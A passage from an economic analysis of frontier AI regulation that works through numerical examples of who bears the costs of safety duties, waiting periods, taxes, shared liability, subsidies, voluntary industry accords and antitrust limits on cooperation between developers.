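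Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem especially important. The first is how downstream companies respond when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, they make up the whole shortfall even without a law because they want to reach a certain level of safety, so a legal minimum below that level changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they make up none of it unless a law forces them to.

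The second difference is when the companies agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the developer's fee after it has done its safety work, so a developer that skimps on safety has less to sell and receives a lower fee. In the other model, they agree on the developer's share of the revenue before it does that work. With one developer and one downstream company, either difference alone would prevent a weak rule from backfiring.

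Real contracts could fit either account. A developer has more opportunity to cut its effort under a long fixed-price contract than under one that the parties renegotiate with each new model.

Tsoy's model also shows how a developer and a downstream company divide the cost of a strict rule. Suppose the rule makes the downstream company spend an extra $2 million on safety training, which saves it $1 million in accident costs. Together, the two companies are $1 million worse off. If they have equal bargaining power and the developer charges a flat subscription, the fee falls by $500,000 and each bears half the loss. With 100 such customers, the developer would lose $50 million.

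Final customers could also gain from the same rule. In the model, safety training is a fixed cost, while accident costs grow with sales. Fewer accidents lower the cost of supplying each sale, so prices fall as long as no company leaves the market.

### Moving money and moving effort

Jenkin's principle implies that it should not matter which company the law makes pay. Tsoy finds that this holds for monetary costs. Suppose each use of a model causes 10 cents of damage on average, and the law moves 6 cents of that liability from the downstream company to the developer. The developer raises its fee by 6 cents, and each company earns the same profit and does the same safety work as before.

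The principle fails for safety work because the cost and value of the work depend on who does it. If a developer can fix a fault once for $1 million, while 200 downstream companies would each spend $50,000 fixing it, placing the duty downstream raises the total cost from $1 million to $10 million. Changing the fees between them cannot recover the extra $9 million. Effort is also harder to specify in a contract than payment. A downstream company can see whether its supplier has paid a bill, but it may not be able to tell how thoroughly the supplier tested a model.

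Some duties belong with downstream companies rather than the developer. A hospital software company knows more about medical mistakes than the developer does, and its data may be far more useful for preventing them. Legislators could make developers responsible for faults that affect most uses, and downstream companies responsible for risks specific to their products. If a law covers only downstream companies, setting the standard just below current practice is the riskiest choice.

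Neither model applies well to catastrophic misuse. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and both models assume that safer products save companies money or bring in more revenue. A safeguard against biological weapons may do neither, so without a law, neither company has much reason to pay for it, regardless of which one is responsible for it.

### Paperwork, monitoring or a wait

| Form of the rule | Who mainly pays | What is lost |
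|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty, such as an audit | Developers' owners, and customers if a firm leaves | Possible competitors |
| Per-use duty, such as monitoring | Customers, if every seller must comply | Some sales worth more than they cost to supply |
| Waiting period | Owners, and customers who get better models later | Time, and perhaps a lead over exempt rivals |
| Tax on each use | The same people as a per-use duty | The same sales, but the government gains revenue |
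| Liability for harm | Owners and customers, then victims if the developer runs out of money | Compensation for the largest harms |

One of Amodei's November 2026 proposals would legally require a developer with a much stronger new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for frontier research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment.

The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose researchers work 1.5 times as fast with it. During a 60-day wait, they do work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. If the new model makes them s times as fast, a wait of w days sets them back by

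w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait slows a developer down only a little when the model hardly helps research, and the most when the model would speed research up a great deal. Extra time to check the model is also likely to be most valuable in the second case. A fixed fee is the same in both cases.

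The developer could presumably still sell the new model during the wait, so today's customers might lose nothing, though they would get its successors later. In the earlier example of a model that brings in $100 million a week for 40 weeks, a 20-day setback would cost the developer about $22 million in interest if every later model were equally late, or about $286 million if competition forced the developer to retire the model on the original date.

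A law like this would need to define "much stronger". If it compared each model with the one before, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this, because the small steps would add up.

### Why a tax may not be enough

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax on harmful products, equal to the harm they do to others. If a product is worth less than the harm it causes, the tax makes it unprofitable, so the government does not need to decide which products to allow.

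In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that such a tax can fail for AI because developers and regulators disagree about the risks. In their model, a single developer can release a product to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of people. The test may harm others, but it also reveals something about the risk before the developer decides on a wider release.

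Suppose a product is worth $100 million to its customers. The regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm to others, while the developer honestly expects $60 million. If the government taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $60 million and releases the product. If the regulator was right, the developer owes $50 million more than it earned from sales. When the law caps the developer's payment at its revenue, the victims or taxpayers bear that $50 million.

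The government could stop the release by charging the expected $150 million in advance, but it would still have difficulty getting the developer to run a test of the right size. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that taxes in advance may lead to too much experimentation. An optimistic developer expects the test to lead to a profitable release, so it values the test more than society does. For one plausible setting in their model (α = 0.5), a developer that values what it will learn twice as much, relative to the cost of the test, runs the test on four times as many people.

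A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. The regulator cannot find out by asking, because pessimists would pay a lower tax, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend two stages of approval. The regulator first either allows full release or sets a maximum number of test users. After the test, it allows a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this achieves the best possible result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company restricting access to learn about risks.

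In this model, the developer's owners pay for the restriction through lost sales. Customers lose nothing because the developer, which has no rivals, would have charged them all the product was worth to them. In a competitive market, customers would also lose part of the benefit while they waited.

The case for approval depends on the regulator's judgment. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs and assume that the regulator shares them, but a regulator that exaggerated the risk could block useful products. They accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. Approval after a test is also useless if the developer cannot reverse the release. If a developer published a model's weights as part of the test, the regulator could not get every copy deleted.

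### When the damage exceeds what a developer can pay

Legal liability works much like a tax on harm, except that the money goes to the victims. If a developer expects to pay 5 cents in damages per use, its marginal cost rises by 5 cents, and customers bear part of that through higher prices. Liability works less well for rare disasters too large for any one company to cover.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay its full liability, its rivals cover the rest. This resembles the funds through which American insurers cover claims against an insurer that fails. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

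Suppose an AI system causes $125 billion of damage, the amount Friedman gives for Hurricane Katrina, and the developer responsible can pay $50 billion. Under ordinary liability, the victims are not compensated for the other $75 billion. Under Friedman's proposal, three rivals with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would cover it by paying $37.5 billion, $22.5 billion and $15 billion.

The formula also affects who pays before any disaster happens. If the chance of this disaster were 0.1% a year, the three rivals would together expect to pay $75 million a year. A share based on revenue would grow with sales, so developers would treat it as a marginal cost and pass part of it on to customers. If the share instead depended on the size of a developer's largest model, extra sales would not raise it, so the owners would bear it and have a reason to train smaller models.

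Friedman's main argument is that developers would monitor one another if they had to pay for one another's disasters. They might share safety tools or agree on outside audits. But a developer could take more risks if others paid for the consequences. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible developer use up its own money first, or by treating its rivals' payments as loans to it.

Some problems would remain. A careful small developer could go bankrupt because of a larger rival's mistake. Even the whole industry together could not pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, whose cost Friedman puts at $16 trillion for the United States alone. And if courts seldom held the first developer liable, its rivals would have little to fear.

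### Who funds the safety work

A law can require safety work without making developers pay for all of it. If developers buy their own audits, their owners bear most of the cost, and each developer may look for a lenient auditor. The state could instead charge developers a fee and choose the auditors. The owners would pay about the same, but the auditors would have less reason to please them.

How a state divides a fee matters more to small developers than to large ones. Suppose a regulator costs $20 million a year and oversees two developers, one with $60 billion in annual revenue and one with $600 million.

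| How the state divides the $20 million | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $10 million (0.02% of revenue) | $10 million (1.7% of revenue) |
| By revenue | $19.8 million (0.03% of revenue) | $0.2 million (0.03% of revenue) |

An equal fee could discourage the smaller developer from staying. Customers would pay part of a fee based on revenue.

Public money makes sense when most of the benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy AI models. Taxpayers then bear the cost, and developers have no reason to raise prices or leave. In Tsoy's model, subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits. Subsidising downstream companies increases safety if they already do some of the work themselves. Otherwise, the subsidy should go to the developer.

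A subsidy can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer planned to spend $80 million on safety, receives a $50 million grant and then spends $100 million. The public has paid $50 million for $20 million of extra safety work, and the other $30 million goes to the developer's owners. A grant is less likely to be wasted this way if it funds work the developer has no commercial reason to do, such as testing for biological weapons risks.

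Legislators could also require developers to use a certain share of their computing power for safety research. This requirement would scale with a developer's size without the state having to set a fee. In Gan's scenario, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A law could, for example, raise the safety share to 10%.

If every developer took the extra five points from the capacity they sell to customers, they would have 11% less to sell. At a demand elasticity of 1.1, prices would rise by about 11% and developers' revenue would fall by only about 1%, so customers would pay nearly all of the cost. If developers took the five points from capability research, customers would wait longer for better models. A law that let developers choose where the five points came from would therefore let them decide who bore the burden.

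A required share is also hard to enforce. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so developers could count ordinary product work as safety research. The requirement could also speed up the race, as compulsory safety spending did in Gan's model.

### Reaching every seller

A per-use cost hurts a developer much less when all its rivals face the same cost. A federal law could cover every company that sells a model in the United States, including foreign developers and the companies hosting open-weight models that current state laws leave out. A federal law that copied the state laws would save developers some duplicated paperwork but still leave out the same companies.

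A national law cannot protect a developer's sales in other countries, where its foreign rivals may not have to pay for the same safety measures. An international agreement could, but the governments involved would have to pay for inspectors and agree on what the inspectors may see. Taxpayers would therefore bear part of the cost of covering all developers. Rules that apply to sales within a market, like the EU's, cover some foreign rivals without an agreement.

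Developers could also agree on common standards themselves. The White House accord of September 2026, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, commits six American companies to certain safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also provides for oversight by company boards.

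These are mainly fixed costs, so the signatories' owners will probably bear most of them. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory could reduce its costs by doing less than it promised. The accord also leaves out Amazon and Moonshot, whose open-weight models compete with the signatories' products. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the move towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would remove the option of doing less than promised, but it would cover more companies only if the law also applied to non-signatories.

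News outlets have also reported on an industry body that would set safety standards. Who paid for such a body would depend on how it set its membership fees, as with the regulator in the example above. Its standards could affect the division of costs more than its fees, because large members might choose standards that they already meet and smaller rivals do not.

### When an agreement between rivals becomes a cartel

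Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to raise prices or restrict output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

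In the four-firm example, an agreement to run safety checks and an agreement to limit output both raise the price, but only the second raises the developers' profit, so courts might treat the two differently. If the four developers agreed to run the $1 safety check on every unit, the price would rise from $9.00 to $9.80 and their total profit would fall from $64 million to $57.8 million. If they instead agreed to sell only 10 million units between them, the price would rise to $15 and their total profit to $100 million.

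This comparison is less useful when chips are scarce, because an agreement to move chips from customers to safety research could increase developers' revenue even if they made it in good faith. An agreement to delay new models is also hard to judge, because prices don't reflect the improvements customers lose.

Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably survive a court challenge, but suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could cover shared tests and safety research while leaving talks about prices or sales illegal. A legislature could also write the standard itself. Developers would then not need an agreement with one another, and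 the law could cover rivals that would never have signed one.

### Two rules with the same cost

Suppose three of the four developers in the earlier example are American and one is foreign, and all their customers are in the United States. Congress is considering two rules, each requiring $15.2 million of safety work. The first imposes a fixed duty on the American developers that costs each $5.07 million per model. The second requires the $1 safety check on every unit sold in the country, whoever sells it. Developing a model costs $12 million, as in the example on entry.

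The table shows gains and losses compared with having no rule. In the middle column, one American developer decides not to develop another model, and nobody takes its place.

| | Fixed national rule, current models | Fixed national rule, next models | Per-use rule on all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (no rule: $9.00) | $9.00 | $10.00 | $9.80 |
| Customers (millions) | $0 | −$15.5 | −$12.5 |
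| Owners of the three American developers (millions) | −$15.2 | +$3.9 | −$4.7 |
| Owners of the foreign developer (millions) | $0 | +$9.0 | −$1.6 |

At first, American owners pay the whole cost of the fixed rule, and customers pay none of it. But each American developer now earns $16 million from a model that costs it $17.07 million to develop and approve. Once one of them drops out, the price rises to $10. The two that remain gain more than the third loses, and the foreign developer gains even more because it never had to comply.

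The result is different if another exempt foreign developer is ready to enter. It would earn $16 million from a $12 million model, so it would take the departing firm's place and the price would return to $9. The remaining American developers would still be losing money and would eventually leave too. Customers would pay nothing extra, but they would be buying only from companies the rule did not cover.

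Under the per-use rule, customers pay about two-thirds of the cost from the start. Each developer earns $14.44 million from a model, which still covers the $12 million it spent on development, so all four stay. As before, the sales lost to the higher price add $3.5 million to the cost of the safety work.

A fixed duty of less than $4 million per model would keep every American developer in the market, so customers would not pay for it. The effect of the per-use rule depends on whether it reaches the foreign developer. If that developer avoided the check, it would gain $5.2 million, and American owners would lose $9.1 million instead of $4.7 million.
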